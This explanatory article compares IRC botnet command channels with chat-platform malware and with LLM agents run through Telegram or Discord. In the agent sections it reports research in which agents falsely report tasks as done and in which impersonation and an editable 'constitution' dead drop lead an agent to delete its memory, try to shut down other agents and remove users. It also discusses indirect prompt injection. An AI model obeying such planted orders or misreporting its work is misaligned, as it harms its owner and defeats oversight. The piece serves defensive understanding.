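# Chat platforms as command channels, from IRC botnets to AI agents

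## What is a command channel, and why compare botnets with AI agents?

A command channel carries orders to a program on a distant computer and carries results back. Security writers call it command and control, or C2, and the idea comes from the study of botnets. A bot is a program on a hijacked computer that carries out orders sent from elsewhere. A botnet is a group of bots controlled by one person or group, called the operator. Operators have used botnets to send spam, steal passwords and flood websites with traffic. *The Zombie Roundup* (Cooke, Jahanian and McPherson, 2005) distinguishes bots from other malicious software by this channel. A bot may spread like a worm and hide like a virus, but it also has a connection to a controller.

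An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT, to choose actions. It carries them out with tools such as a browser, an email account or a shell, which runs typed commands. The agent's owner is the person who set it up and for whom it acts. Many owners direct their agents through messaging apps. OpenClaw, a widely used open-source example, runs a program called a gateway, which connects the model and its tools to Telegram, Discord, WhatsApp and similar services.

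In outline, a bot and an agent are built in much the same way. Each runs unattended, stays in contact with a server on the internet, receives text messages, acts on them with whatever rights it has on the machine, and sends back replies. Security researchers have studied this arrangement in botnets for more than twenty years, so we can ask how much of what they learned applies to agents.

Bots and AI agents differ greatly, though. A botnet operator installs a bot without the computer owner's consent, while an agent's owner installs it on purpose. A bot responds only to a fixed set of commands, but an agent takes orders in ordinary language. The agent's work also includes reading text that strangers wrote, such as emails, web pages and other people's messages in a group chat.

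A bot responds to a fixed set of commands, but those commands can still give its operator wide control of a machine. *BotSniffer* (Gu, Zhang and Lee, 2008) describes Bobax, a spam-sending bot that recognised six types of command, including sending spam, scanning other machines and updating itself. *Command and Control Structures in Malware* (Dittrich and Dietrich, 2007) reproduces a 2005 chat log in which an operator logs in to a bot and uses a remote shell on the hijacked machine. With a shell, an operator can run almost anything. The bot itself, however, cannot make sense of a sentence that its programmer did not provide for.

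Bots began as legitimate tools that helped to run busy channels on IRC (Internet Relay Chat), a text chat system with named channels that many people can join. Eggdrop, from 1993, was among the first. Cooke and colleagues recount that bots that attacked other IRC users came later, and that attackers began to infect other people's computers because few people would lend them for that purpose. Telegram still calls any automated account a bot, harmless or not, so "bot account" is a less ambiguous term for these.

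### One order in five steps

A botnet operator might post a harmless order in an IRC channel, such as telling the connected bots to report which operating system their computers run. An AI agent's owner might send the agent the same order on Discord. In both cases, a sender writes the order, a platform carries it, a program on the target machine receives it, software turns the text into an instruction, and the machine acts on it.

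A program receiving a command can identify the sender only by what arrives with the message, such as a name, an account number or perhaps a password. Most IRC networks lacked strong authentication, so operators typically had to give their bots a password before commanding them. On Discord, users can change their display names at will. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers probed a handful of OpenClaw agents for two weeks, and one researcher took on the display name of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already talked, the agent checked the user ID, which had not changed, and refused. In a new private channel, it accepted the researcher as its owner and deleted its own memory files on request. Finding the real person behind a command is harder than impersonating someone, because operators route their connections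 through intermediate machines known as stepping stones. Defenders who do find the sender can stop the commands at their source by closing the account or through an arrest.

The people who run the platform have the best view of the command channel. Dittrich and Dietrich report that IRC administrators watched for thousands of "users" joining a channel within a short time or moving between channels together. One owner chatting with one agent produces no such pattern. Whoever runs the platform can also close the channel, and Gu and colleagues call the command channel the weakest link of a botnet because the operator loses control if it is interrupted. Forgery at this step means making a message look as if the platform delivered it. Telegram can send messages to a web address that a developer supplies, and anyone else who learned the address could post fake ones to it, so Telegram's *Bots FAQ*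 recommends putting a secret string in the address.

On a hijacked computer, the bot itself receives the commands. In OpenClaw, the gateway receives them, using a secret string called a bot token to log in to Telegram or Discord. The gateway can block strangers' messages before they reach the model. On most chat channels, according to OpenClaw's *Security* page, an unknown sender gets a pairing code in reply, and the message goes no further unless the owner approves. Approved senders go on an allowlist, a file on the machine that records whose messages the agent may obey. OpenClaw treats anyone who can edit the gateway's settings as a trusted operator, so an intruder with that access can add a name to the list instead of forging a message. An observer on the local network can see a bot's or agent's connection to a server, including its timing and volume, even where encryption hides the text.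 Blocking that connection or cleaning the machine stops only that one bot or agent.

Bots and agents differ in how they interpret messages. A bot compares the text with its list of commands, and a message that matches nothing has no effect. To forge an order, an outsider needs the right syntax and, usually, the password. An agent's gateway passes the message to the model along with instruction files, stored memory, earlier conversation and often quoted messages or fetched pages, and the model's next action depends on all of it. A sentence in an email can therefore act as an order. This is indirect prompt injection, and, as OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* page acknowledges, it can happen even when only the owner can message the agent. Bots and agents also differ in what an investigator can observe. An analyst who captures a bot can read all its commands in the code, but an agent has no such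 list. OpenClaw keeps session transcripts on disk, which help an investigator and also any intruder who can open the files. The model may break the chain by declining an order, but the false owner on Discord shows how much that can depend on which conversation the order arrives in.

Actions leave traces whatever the command channel looks like. Gu and colleagues cite a study of thousands of IRC botnets in which about 53% of the commands related to scanning for other machines and 14.4% to downloading programs, both of which show up in network traffic. An agent's harmful actions are harder to spot because its owner also uses it to send email and run programs. The agent's report of what it did can also be false. In several of the cases that Shapira and colleagues document, agents reported a task as done when the state of the computer showed otherwise, though nobody had forged the reports. An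 owner can limit harm from an agent's actions by removing tools, requiring approval for each shell command or running the agent in a sandbox, a walled-off part of the system. OpenClaw advises owners to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to plan so that the damage is limited when that happens.

### Push and pull

Operators can send commands in two styles, push and pull. In the push style, as Gu and colleagues define it, bots stay connected to a server and receive each command as soon as the operator issues it. IRC is the standard example. In the pull style, the operator leaves a command in a file, typically on a web server, and the bots check the file periodically. The operator gives up real-time control because a command takes effect only when a bot next checks the file, but the delay can be short. One web-based bot checked its command file every five seconds.

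Telegram defines push and pull by who opens the connection, whereas Gu and colleagues define them by timing. Telegram's *Marvin's Marvellous Guide to All Things Webhook* uses "pull" when the developer's program connects to Telegram and asks for new messages, and "push" when Telegram connects to the developer's server, an arrangement known as a webhook. The two definitions can classify the same channel differently. An IRC bot, for example, opens its own connection but still gets its commands at once. Similarly, OpenClaw by default fetches Telegram messages by long polling, in which the gateway sends a request and the server holds it open until a message arrives or a time limit runs out. This is pull by Telegram's definition, but the owner hardly notices a delay.

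With a webhook, Telegram opens the connection, so the program needs a server that Telegram can reach from outside, with an open port and an encryption certificate. A program that opens the connection itself needs none of these and works from behind an ordinary home router. It can therefore run on a hijacked family computer or, in the case of an agent, on its owner's laptop.

Agents also have a slower kind of pull that needs no new message. A heartbeat is a scheduled turn in which the agent checks a task file and acts on what it finds, by default every 30 minutes in the OpenClaw version that Shapira and colleagues used. If the file includes an instruction to check email, the agent pulls in whatever strangers have sent since the last turn. The mechanism was unreliable during their study, where scheduled tasks often failed to run and people initiated most of what the agents did.

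### Central, relayed and peer-to-peer layouts

The layout of a botnet determines how much a defender learns from capturing one bot. In a central layout, every bot connects to a machine that the operator controls, often called a handler. Stacheldraht, a tool for flooding websites, worked this way. Dittrich and Dietrich explain that such networks stayed small because a typical Unix machine allowed only 1,024 open files and connections at a time, which limited a handler to roughly a thousand bots. Each bot carried a built-in list of handlers, often at least three. If defenders disabled all of them, the operator lost the bot unless it got a new list. Tracing was easy because one bot's connections led to the handlers, and a handler's files or traffic led to all the other bots. Around 1999 and 2000, defenders who started from a single attacking machine could at best take down a network of several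 hundred bots within hours.

IRC put a relay between the operator and the bots. Its servers pass messages to one another, so the operator can command a bot on a different server without connecting to it directly. The servers could also carry far more bots than a handler could. In 2006, a medium to large botnet had on the order of 10,000 bots. If the traffic is encrypted, tracing an order from a known bot back to the operator is nearly impossible, because nothing links the bot's connection to the operator's among perhaps hundreds of thousands of connections.

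In a peer-to-peer layout the bots pass commands among themselves. The operator can give an order to any one of them, and each passes it on a limited number of times until all have seen it. Defenders have no central server to seize. Cooke and colleagues rated peer-to-peer networks as harder to detect and more likely to survive than central ones, but also as harder to design and slower to deliver messages. IRC is hard to classify as either central or peer-to-peer. Cooke and colleagues wrote that it could count as central, although the communication between its servers and between its users is more like that of a peer-to-peer system. Dittrich and Dietrich list it as a separate structure, and the main difference they see for defenders between IRC and a handler network is that the IRC relay prevents direct tracing.

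An agent on Telegram or Discord has a relayed layout, in which the owner and the gateway both connect to the platform, so the gateway's traffic does not reveal where the owner is. A botnet puts many machines on one channel, but OpenClaw recommends one trusted user per gateway. Capturing a gateway therefore normally exposes only one owner's affairs, and closing a channel cuts off only one owner's agents. This separation weakens when agents share a chat server and can read each other's messages.

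### Three situations that look alike

To an outside observer, a machine that exchanges messages with Discord or Telegram could be in any of three situations, each of which calls for a different response.

The computer may be running an agent under its owner's instructions. In that case nothing is wrong, and blocking the traffic would only break a tool somebody wants. A company may still object if an employee installed the agent on an office computer without asking, but that is a policy dispute.

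A machine may be running its owner's AI agent under an outsider's control. In *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to store a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time, and rules added later led the agent to try to shut down other agents and remove people from the server. The agent also shared the link with other agents without being asked. The document served as a dead drop, the botnet term for a place where an operator leaves orders for collection. The researcher's control was incomplete, since it also involved prompting the agent in chat to look up the day's rules, and the experiment took place in a laboratory with few restrictions on the agents' tools. Even so, the paper shows an agent doing a bot's work using only the software its owner had installed,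 with no malicious program on the machine for antivirus software to find.

The machine may instead have ordinary malware on it that uses a chat or AI service to carry its orders. MITRE's *Web Service* entry, part of a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers malware that receives commands and returns results through a legitimate site, for example by posting a comment or updating a document. A companion entry covers one-way use, where the site carries only the commands. Attackers still use this method. In September 2026 the FBI's *Update on Government of Iran Cyber Actors’ Deployment of Telegram C2* described HEAVYGRAM, malware that Iranian state hackers have used against dissidents and journalists since autumn 2023. The hackers tricked their targets into installing it by offering IT help. A month later, *CikaBika Bot RAT Uses Discord for C&C* (Arghire, 2026) described malware that arrives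 by phishing and takes its commands through Discord.

Malware can use an AI service as a command channel without being an AI agent. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a backdoor that used a programming interface from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to store and relay commands. The backdoor fetched these commands and ran them. OpenAI's service did the job that an IRC channel would have done in 2005, and the backdoor did not need a model to make decisions.

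CLOSEDQUORUM is harder to classify. Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, describes it as malware with fully autonomous command and control, and Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) reports that it uses several LLMs to select its attack actions. Nobody has confirmed its use in a real attack. It resembles a bot because no victim would agree to install it, and an agent because models choose what it does. If such malware spreads, cutting the operator's channel may achieve little, because the malware would keep running without new orders.

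## How did IRC botnets work?

IRC started in the late 1980s as a way for users of a bulletin-board system, a dial-up forerunner of web forums, to chat. *Internet Relay Chat Protocol* (Oikarinen and Reed, 1993) sets out the rules that let different programs take part. An IRC network consists of servers linked in a tree, with a single route between any two. A user connects to one server with a chat program, called a client, and chooses a nickname that nobody else on the network is using.

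A channel's name usually starts with a # sign. When one member sends a message to the channel, the servers copy it to all the others. Users can also send private messages to a single nickname. A channel is created when the first person joins and disappears when the last one leaves, so nobody has to register it.

Whoever creates a channel becomes its channel operator and has an @ sign next to their nickname. A botnet's operator normally holds this rank in the botnet's channel. Channel operators can eject members, restrict who may join and prevent other members from setting the topic, a line of text that the server sends to everyone who enters. In an ordinary channel, the topic might announce the subject of discussion.

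IRC messages are single lines of text, at most 512 characters long. Oikarinen and Reed point out that the simplest client is any program that can open a connection to the server. A programmer therefore needs very little code to put an automated participant in a channel.

### From channel helpers to Agobot

Early IRC bots did chores and provided entertainment. *The Evolution of Malicious IRC Bots* (Canavan, 2005) lists scripts that logged channel statistics, ran trivia games, distributed files and insulted people at random. Robey Pointer wrote Eggdrop to watch over a single channel. Its "botnet" feature linked several copies so that they could share ban lists and assign channel rights securely. Canavan doubts that Pointer imagined anyone using this design for crime, but considers it a perfect framework for the networks that came later.

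IRC users fought over control of channels. If the link between two servers failed, the network split in two and each half kept its own version of the channel. A channel operator whose server went down lost operator status, and another member received it. Users with grudges began using scripts to attack servers, cause such splits and take over channels, and they soon used the same scripts against one another's computers. *Tracking Botnets* (Provos, 2007) calls these fights the IRC wars and counts them among the first documented distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many computers flood a target with traffic until it fails. Cooke and colleagues explain that bots also hid the attacker, because the flood came from the bots' addresses.

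In June 1999 PrettyPark became the first worm to use IRC for remote control. It could report a computer's Windows version, collect dial-up passwords and download updates to itself. Few attackers copied it at the time. Instead, attackers built bots out of mIRC, a popular Windows chat program that had gained a powerful scripting language earlier in 1999. These bots, called GT bots for "Global Threat", appeared in late 2000. A typical package combined a copy of mIRC, scripts that watched the channel for trigger words and a small tool that hid the chat window from the computer's owner. In one package that Canavan took apart, the copy of mIRC was harmless by itself and had the name of a font file. GT bots were bulky, at more than a megabyte. Their users mostly wanted to knock rivals offline.

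Administrators of public IRC networks fought botnets, and DALnet, one of the larger networks, had a team that worked full time against them and similar threats. According to Canavan, this made large botnets so hard to run on public networks that most operators moved to private servers, usually on hijacked machines with fast connections.

SDBot, which appeared in early 2002, was a single program with a built-in IRC client. It checked each incoming line against a list of command words, one at a time, and ran the matching function. Its author published the source code and let anyone reuse it with attribution. The Honeynet Project (2005), a research group that studies attackers by letting them break into decoy computers, thought the code was poor but found the SDBot family to be the most active. Cooke and colleagues report that SDBot had more than 4,000 variants by August 2004 and that the code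 contained comments from many different programmers.

Agobot was better engineered. Its modular design let an attacker add a command or a new way of spreading without changing the rest of the code, and it could detect the tools that analysts use to study malware. One offshoot could communicate over a peer-to-peer chat network instead of IRC. The source code appeared on various websites in April 2004, so other people could already build their own versions when police arrested the author, a young German man, the following month. The antivirus company Sophos listed more than 500 versions in March 2005, and Provos gives a figure of more than 1,500 two years later.

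### One bot's session

The Honeynet Project published a log of a newly installed bot connecting to its server. *A Multifaceted Approach to Understanding the Botnet Phenomenon* (Abu Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues, 2006) describes much the same sequence and presents it as common to all IRC botnets.

The bot's code contained a server name, which the bot looked up in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, to get a numerical IP address. A name was more useful to the operator than a fixed address because the operator could point the name to another machine if defenders blocked the address. Some bots deleted themselves when the lookup returned an address on the local network, a sign that something was wrong.

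Next the bot connects, supplies a server password if it needs one, and picks a nickname that follows a pattern, such as a country code or Windows version followed by random digits. The digits make duplicate names unlikely, and the prefix gives the operator information about the machine. The server also has to accept the nickname. The Honeynet Project watched one operator send about 3,000 bots to a server whose software rejected the first character of their new nicknames, so the bots could not log in and the operator lost them.

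Once the server accepts the nickname, the bot joins its operator's channel, often with another password, and receives the channel's topic, text that it carries out as a command. If the topic contains no command, most bots wait. In the published log, the topic told bots to scan for other computers with a particular Windows flaw, for an unlimited time and without reporting their progress. Because each bot receives the topic when it joins, the operator can be away when the bot gets its command. Bots obeyed the topic without asking for a password, but in the logged channel only a channel operator could change it. Abu Rajab and colleagues found that 80% of the commands set as topics told bots to scan.

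For more immediate commands, the operator logs in to the bots with a password and types into the channel, and the server relays the command to every bot there. Provos reproduces a status request from January 2007. The operator typed a single word, and a bot whose nickname began with "ITA" answered in a mixture of Italian and English. It gave the processor speed (1,833 MHz), the memory and disk space, the Windows version and how long the computer had been running (2 hours and 16 minutes). The request changed nothing on the machine, but it revealed the user's name and part of the IP address. Provos notes that operators valued such details when they planned to sell or rent out their bots.

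Bots posted their answers in the channel like any other message. If 10,000 bots each confirmed a password, they produced 10,000 lines of text, so many commands had an option to keep the bots silent.

The commands that operators sent live were more varied than those they set in channel topics. In the logs of Abu Rajab and colleagues, about a third of live commands dealt with control, such as telling bots to join or leave a channel, and 28% dealt with scanning. Only 7% ordered an attack on another computer. Operators of small botnets, with fewer than 250 machines online, used a larger share of their commands for control and for finding out what the machines could do.

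### Researchers in the channel

A bot has to carry everything it needs to find and enter its channel, so anyone who captures the bot can enter too. The Honeynet Project put three machines on German networks, one of them running an unpatched version of Windows 2000. Malware typically infected such a computer in less than ten minutes, and in one case in only a few seconds. A filter between the Windows machine and the internet recorded the bot's attempts to log in and blocked the operator's commands, so that the captured bot could not harm anyone. The recording contained the server's address, the channel name, the nickname pattern and any passwords.

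With these details, the researchers could enter the channel. An ordinary chat program could expose them by answering an automatic query with its own name and version. It also did not respond to the operator's commands, which was noticeable in botnets of fewer than about 50 machines. Operators banned such visitors or flooded them with traffic. The German branch of the project therefore wrote its own client, named drone, which could watch many botnets at once and change its apparent address. The team also tried to make drone answer commands properly, but scaled this back because the commands varied too much and some operators had translated the replies into their own languages.

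In *Botnet Tracking*, Freiling, Holz and Wicherski (2005) used the same client with two sensors, one a vulnerable Windows machine and the other a program that only imitated vulnerable services. The program was better at collecting malware because a badly aimed attack could crash a real Windows machine but not the program. In one week it gathered more than 5,500 files, about 800 of them distinct.

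Abu Rajab and colleagues ran each captured bot on a private IRC server to learn which commands it understood and how it replied. Their program acted as the operator and sent a long series of known commands. It could put them in the channel topic, because bots execute commands there without requiring a password. Of 192 bots, 138 responded. The researchers turned the responses into a template for a decoy, which then joined the real channel and replied as that kind of bot would, with plausible figures for memory and disk space. The decoy left after about two hours and came back within ten minutes under a new name.

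*My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)* (2007), a later paper by the same group, draws on a longer period of tracking and examines why estimates of botnet size differ so much.

| Study | Period | Botnets followed | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeynet Project | Four months to March 2005 | Just over 100, about 35 still active at the end | 226,585 IP addresses; botnets of a few hundred to 50,000 machines |
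| Freiling and colleagues | Five months to March 2005 | About 180, about 60 still active at the end | More than 300,000 IP addresses; botnets of a few hundred to 50,000 machines |
| Abu Rajab and colleagues, 2006 | More than three months from February 2006 | 192 | A few hundred to a few thousand bots online at once; more than 15,000 over the life of some botnets |
| Abu Rajab and colleagues, 2007 | 300 days | 472 channels | 426,279 IP addresses or 1,153,371 user IDs |

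The two German studies used the same client over nearly the same months, so the totals of Freiling and colleagues probably include most of what the Honeynet Project had counted. Both teams guessed that attackers controlled more than a million computers worldwide. They presented this estimate as optimistic because it assumed that they were tracking a significant share of all botnets and that none of the servers hid their members.

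### Why the sizes disagreed

Much of the disagreement about botnet size came from counting different things. The 2007 paper distinguishes a botnet's footprint, the number of machines infected over its lifetime, from its live population, the number in the channel at one moment. For three botnets that Abu Rajab and colleagues plotted in 2006, the average footprint was above 10,000, but at most about 3,000 bots were online at the same time. In the longer data set, some footprints exceeded 100,000, while live populations normally stayed in the low thousands.

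Far fewer bots were online at any one time than had been infected in total, partly because bots did not stay in the channel for long. On average a bot spent about 25 minutes there, and 90% left within 50 minutes. Abu Rajab and colleagues were not certain why. They suggest that infected computers were unstable or went into hibernation, and they often saw operators order bots to leave. The number online also rose and fell over each 24 hours. An order typed into the channel therefore reached only a fraction of the infected machines, while one in the channel topic could reach the rest as they came back. A flooding attack at a set time can use only the bots online at that moment, but an operator who harvests passwords over several weeks can use a much larger share of the infected machines.

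Even with a fixed definition, it was hard to tell one machine from another. The 2007 data contain 1,153,371 bots by user ID but only 426,279 by IP address, and neither total is the number of computers. Many home connections get a new address from time to time, which makes one computer look like several, while computers that share a router can look like one. A machine could also belong to more than one botnet, and the Honeynet Project knew of a home computer with 16 different bots.

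Operators further distorted bot counts by ordering bots to open extra connections, known as clones. In 20 botnets with a combined footprint of about 130,000, Abu Rajab and colleagues counted 2,383,500 clones, excluding those made to overwhelm a server. Operators also lent or moved bots from one channel to another, so a researcher watching both could count the same machines twice.

Of the botnets, 48% did not reveal any of their members. For these, the researchers checked whether DNS servers around the world had recently looked up the name of the botnet's IRC server. A positive result meant that at least one computer using that DNS server had asked for the name, but it did not show how many had. About 11% of the 800,000 DNS servers tested showed signs of at least one botnet. The 2007 paper warns that this does not mean that 11% of all computers were infected.

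Dagon and colleagues studied botnets without entering their channels. They had the DNS entry for a botnet's server changed so that the bots connected to a sinkhole, a machine run by the researchers, and they found botnets of up to 350,000 bots. This figure is compatible with a live population of 3,000 because a sinkhole can measure only the footprint and cannot show whether all those machines would have joined the same channel.

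Similar doubts apply to claims about trends in botnet size. Engineers at five large network providers told Cooke and colleagues in 2005 that botnets had shrunk to a few hundred or a few thousand members, down from 80,000 to 140,000 a few years earlier. Operators had good reasons to prefer smaller botnets, which were harder to notice and easier to sell, and faster home connections let each bot send more traffic. But nobody defined membership in either period, so part of the decline may reflect a change in what people counted.

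Estimates of how long botnets lasted also varied. Those that shut down during Abu Rajab and colleagues' study had been active for 47 days on average, and 84% of all the servers were still running when it ended. Arbor Networks, a network security company, reported in a presentation that two thirds of botnets lasted a day or less. It counted every botnet it knew of, including those it was not monitoring. A decoy can enter a channel only after someone has captured and analysed the bot. Many short-lived servers will have gone by then, so the 47-day average probably over-represents longer-lived botnets.

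### What IRC gave operators and what it cost them

IRC delivered an order to thousands of machines almost instantly and needed little new software. Server programs were free and easy to set up, and many attackers had used IRC for years. The Honeynet Project considered the protocol wordier than a botnet required, but using it saved operators from designing their own. This allowed people with few skills to run botnets. Many of the operators the project observed were young men with surprisingly little programming ability, who asked on forums how to compile the code they had downloaded. The more professional ones entered the channel under a one-letter nickname, gave a command and left.

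IRC botnets were limited by their dependence on a few servers. Of the botnets that Abu Rajab and colleagues tracked, 70% used a single server. The rest linked two or more, and half of those had only two. A server's capacity also limited how many bots could be online, and small botnets often reached that limit. Some operators used modified server software with file names that indicated a capacity of 80,000 users, but the Honeynet Project had no way to test that figure.

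Some bots kept infecting other computers even after nobody could command them. Of the 192 bots that Abu Rajab and colleagues captured, 34 began scanning for new victims as soon as they were installed, without waiting for an order. None of the 34 could still reach a working channel, because an IRC network had banned the channel or the server's name no longer resolved to an address.

IRC also let outsiders see the operator's commands. Bots normally sent their passwords and received commands as readable text, so a filter like the Honeynet Project's could pick out both. Some later bots encrypted the connection, which kept eavesdroppers out, but a decoy that joined as a member still received whatever the server sent to the bots. Freiling and colleagues used decoys to observe the commands for 406 DDoS attacks on 179 targets between November 2004 and March 2005.

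Many operators responded by altering the server software so that it no longer announced new arrivals or listed ordinary members, which hid the botnet's size and reduced traffic. A few removed so many standard functions that a normal chat program could not connect. Others tested individual bots to find any that did not respond as expected. These measures slowed infiltration, but the server still had to admit any program that behaved like one of its bots.

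Some attackers still use IRC. *Old-School IRC, New Victims* (2026), by the security company Flare, describes SSHStalker, a botnet that breaks into Linux servers by guessing weak passwords. Flare found a file with almost 7,000 scan results from January 2026, many for machines at cloud providers. The botnet's software includes EnergyMech, which, like Eggdrop, began as a legitimate tool for managing channels. It came with lists of insults, pick-up lines and stock phrases, probably to make the bots' presence look like ordinary chat. Flare's researchers logged in to the botnet's server, on what appeared to be a genuine public IRC network, and saw users connect and disconnect but saw no commands. *Four Seconds to Botnet* (Husch, 2026) describes another program that spreads between Linux machines and receives commands over IRC. The program checks a digital signature on those commands, so an outsider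 who learns the channel name and password still cannot control it.

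## Why did botnet operators move to social media, Telegram and AI services?

IRC botnets depended on a few servers, and their traffic was easy to notice in an office where nobody chatted on IRC. Large web platforms removed both problems. An account on Twitter, Telegram or Discord is free, and the company keeps the servers running, so the operator does not have to rent or hijack one. The traffic is encrypted, and many employers let their staff connect to these platforms.

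In return, the operator depends on the company that runs the platform. The encryption protects messages only on their way to and from the platform, which stores them, can record which addresses connect to the account, and can close the account at any time. Operators who ran private IRC servers on hijacked machines did not depend on such a company. Many operators have therefore looked for ways to use a platform while limiting what it can read or shut down.

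### Orders in public posts

In August 2009, Jose Nazario of Arbor Networks found a botnet that received commands from a Twitter account named "upd4t3". *Who Are These Followers and Followees of the Twitter Botnet* (Peters, 2009) called it the first known case on a microblog. The posts looked like random letters and numbers but were links written in Base64, a standard way of representing data as text that anyone can reverse. Nazario, quoted in ITPro's *Twitter used as command centre to control botnet*, explained that the links led to new commands or to programs for the bots to download and run.

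*When Bots Use Social Media for Command and Control* explains that the bots followed the account through its RSS feed, a list of recent posts in a format meant for software. Anyone could read the feed without logging in, so the bots didn't need Twitter accounts. The feed could only send information to the bots, so they had to return any results by another route. Nazario told SC Magazine that the malware received updates through Twitter every few hours, which helped it avoid antivirus programs.

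In Datamation's *Twitter Security Holes Red Flag for IT*, Nazario warned that botnet traffic to Twitter might get past a company's defences because it went to a legitimate website. SonicWall's *New Botnet controlled via Twitter* (2009), published within a week of the discovery, reports that the operator had also used two smaller services, Jaiku and Tumblr, and that they and Twitter had already suspended the account. Using several platforms gave the operator little protection when the account had the same name on each.

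Operators used other public pages as dead drops too. The security company RSA documented a banking trojan that downloaded a Windows Live profile under the name "ana maria", searched the text for a marker and read the encrypted instructions that followed. Even so, *How Attackers Use Social Networks for Command and Control Operations* (Prince, 2010) described the tactic as quite rare.

A botnet that reads a single account stops receiving orders when the platform closes that account. HAMMERTOSS, a backdoor the security company FireEye identified in early 2015, avoided this by looking for a different Twitter account each day. FireEye's *HAMMERTOSS* (2015) attributes the malware to APT29, a group FireEye suspected was sponsored by the Russian government. The evidence included the group's choice of targets, its apparent breaks on Russian holidays, and its working hours, which matched Moscow time.

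Each copy of HAMMERTOSS calculated a username from the date and a built-in word, such as "Bob". The operator could do the same calculation in advance and register the name only when there was an order to give. If the account did not exist, the malware tried again the next day with a new name. Otherwise, it read a tweet containing a web address and a hashtag. The address led to a page with an ordinary-looking image, on GitHub in FireEye's example. The image file contained encrypted instructions after the picture data. The hashtag gave their position in the file and a few characters of the decryption key, and the rest of the key was inside the malware.

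In that example, the instructions were to list the programs running on the computer and upload the list to a cloud storage account. The hidden data could also include the account's login details, and the operator could collect the results there whenever convenient. Twitter, GitHub and the storage company each handled one part of the exchange. None of them could read the instructions from its own records, because decrypting them required the tweet, the image and a copy of the malware.

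With a copy of HAMMERTOSS, an investigator or Twitter could work out its future usernames. FireEye still expected monitoring to be difficult, since each copy could generate hundreds of names a year and APT29 might register only a few of them. This protection made the channel slower. An operator who missed a day had to wait for the next name, and the copy in FireEye's example checked Twitter only on weekdays, when its traffic would blend in with office use. FireEye thought APT29 kept HAMMERTOSS as a backup in case someone discovered its two main backdoors, and a slow channel is good enough for that.

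FireEye does not explain how it discovered HAMMERTOSS, but it reports that only five of 56 antivirus scanners flagged a sample. Those scanners examined the file and not its traffic, so the result does not measure how much using Twitter helped to hide the backdoor.

Turla, an espionage group that targets governments and diplomats, needed even less from a platform, only a public comment. WeLiveSecurity's *Turla's watering hole campaign* (2017), by researchers at the antivirus company ESET, describes a malicious Firefox extension. A forged copy of a Swiss security company's website prompted visitors to install it. The extension then read the comments under a photo on Britney Spears's Instagram account and calculated a number from each one. Only one comment produced the right number. Invisible characters in that comment marked the letters that completed a shortened web address, which led to a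 server Turla had used before.

Instagram supplied only the location of the server. The extension contacted the server directly for commands to run a file, send or fetch one, or list the contents of a folder, and it sent the results back there. If defenders shut down the server, the operator could post a comment pointing to a new one and delete the old comment. Instagram could also remove the comment, but it would have looked to a moderator like a fan's awkwardly worded praise.

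ESET's researchers found the extension while monitoring websites that Turla had hacked to reach embassy visitors. The shortened link received only 17 clicks in February 2017, around the time someone posted the comment, and the researchers suspected it was a test. The case is good evidence that the method worked, but not that Turla controlled many machines with it.

### Two-way channels on Telegram and Discord

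Operators who sent commands through public posts needed a separate way to get results back from infected computers. Telegram and Discord can carry traffic in both directions. Both offer developers bot accounts, which a program can use to read messages, reply and upload files. Malware on a hijacked computer can use the same functions to receive commands and return results.

*Turning Telegram toxic* (Hofman, 2021) traces the use of Telegram as a command channel to Masad, a data-stealing program that appeared in 2017. Dozens of similar tools followed, many of them available on GitHub. Hofman, a researcher at the security company Check Point, describes one named ToxicEye. The attacker created a Telegram bot account, built the account's details into the malware and emailed it as an attachment. When a victim opened the attachment, the malware connected to Telegram, where the attacker could give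 orders and receive stolen files. ToxicEye could copy passwords, record through the computer's microphone and camera, and encrypt files for ransom.

Hofman says Telegram appealed to criminals because company security tools did not block it, it was stable and easy to use, and it let an attacker control infected computers from a phone almost anywhere. Hofman also says attackers can remain anonymous because registration requires only a mobile number. That anonymity is limited, since many countries require identification to buy a SIM card.

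Check Point saw more than 130 ToxicEye attacks in three months. Hofman advises companies to look for Telegram traffic on networks where nobody is supposed to use the app. Another weakness of the malware is that each copy has to contain the bot token, so anyone who extracts the token can log in to the same bot account.

Later malware that used Telegram infected many more machines. Mascellino (2026), in *Telegram-Based Millenium RAT Campaign Infects 60,000 Devices*, reports that the security company Group-IB counted 62,289 infected devices in more than 160 countries. A RAT, or remote access trojan, is malware that lets someone control a computer from a distance. The total covers every device infected over time, so probably far fewer were online at once.

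Governments have used Telegram in the same way. The FBI alert *Government of Iran Cyber Actors Deploy Telegram C2 to Push Malware* (March 2026) describes the Iranian campaign that used HEAVYGRAM. According to HSToday's article on the alert, *Iranian Cyber Actors Using Telegram for Malware Delivery, FBI FLASH Warns*, the hackers disguised the first part of the malware as a common Windows program and adapted the disguise to the victim. The second part connected the victim's computer to Telegram bot accounts, through which the hackers could take files and screenshots.

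In July 2025 a group named Handala Hack claimed to have stolen information from critics of the Iranian government, and published some of it online. The FBI believes that part of the material came from the Telegram malware. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Handala Hack Tied to HEAVYGRAM Telegram Backdoor That Can Steal Passwords* (2026) reports that HEAVYGRAM can also take data from messaging apps. The hackers had been using Telegram for more than two years by the time of the FBI's alert, and any account closures by Telegram in that time did not end the campaign.

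eSentire's *New Rust Malware ChaosBot Uses Discord for Command and Control* follows a Discord channel in more detail. The security company found ChaosBot on a customer's network in late September 2025. Intruders had entered with stolen login details and used an account with excessive rights to install the malware on other computers. On each new machine, ChaosBot checks that its bot token works and creates a Discord channel named after the computer. It announces the new victim in a general channel and then keeps checking the computer's own channel for messages. An operator can ask for a file or a screenshot, or type a command for Windows to run, and ChaosBot posts the result as an attachment.

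IRC bots shared one channel. Giving each computer its own channel is less convenient for a flooding attack but better for exploring a company's network by hand. It also leaves Discord with an orderly record of the victims, orders and results. eSentire examined more than twelve samples and found only two Discord user accounts issuing the orders, so Discord could have disrupted the whole operation with a few suspensions.

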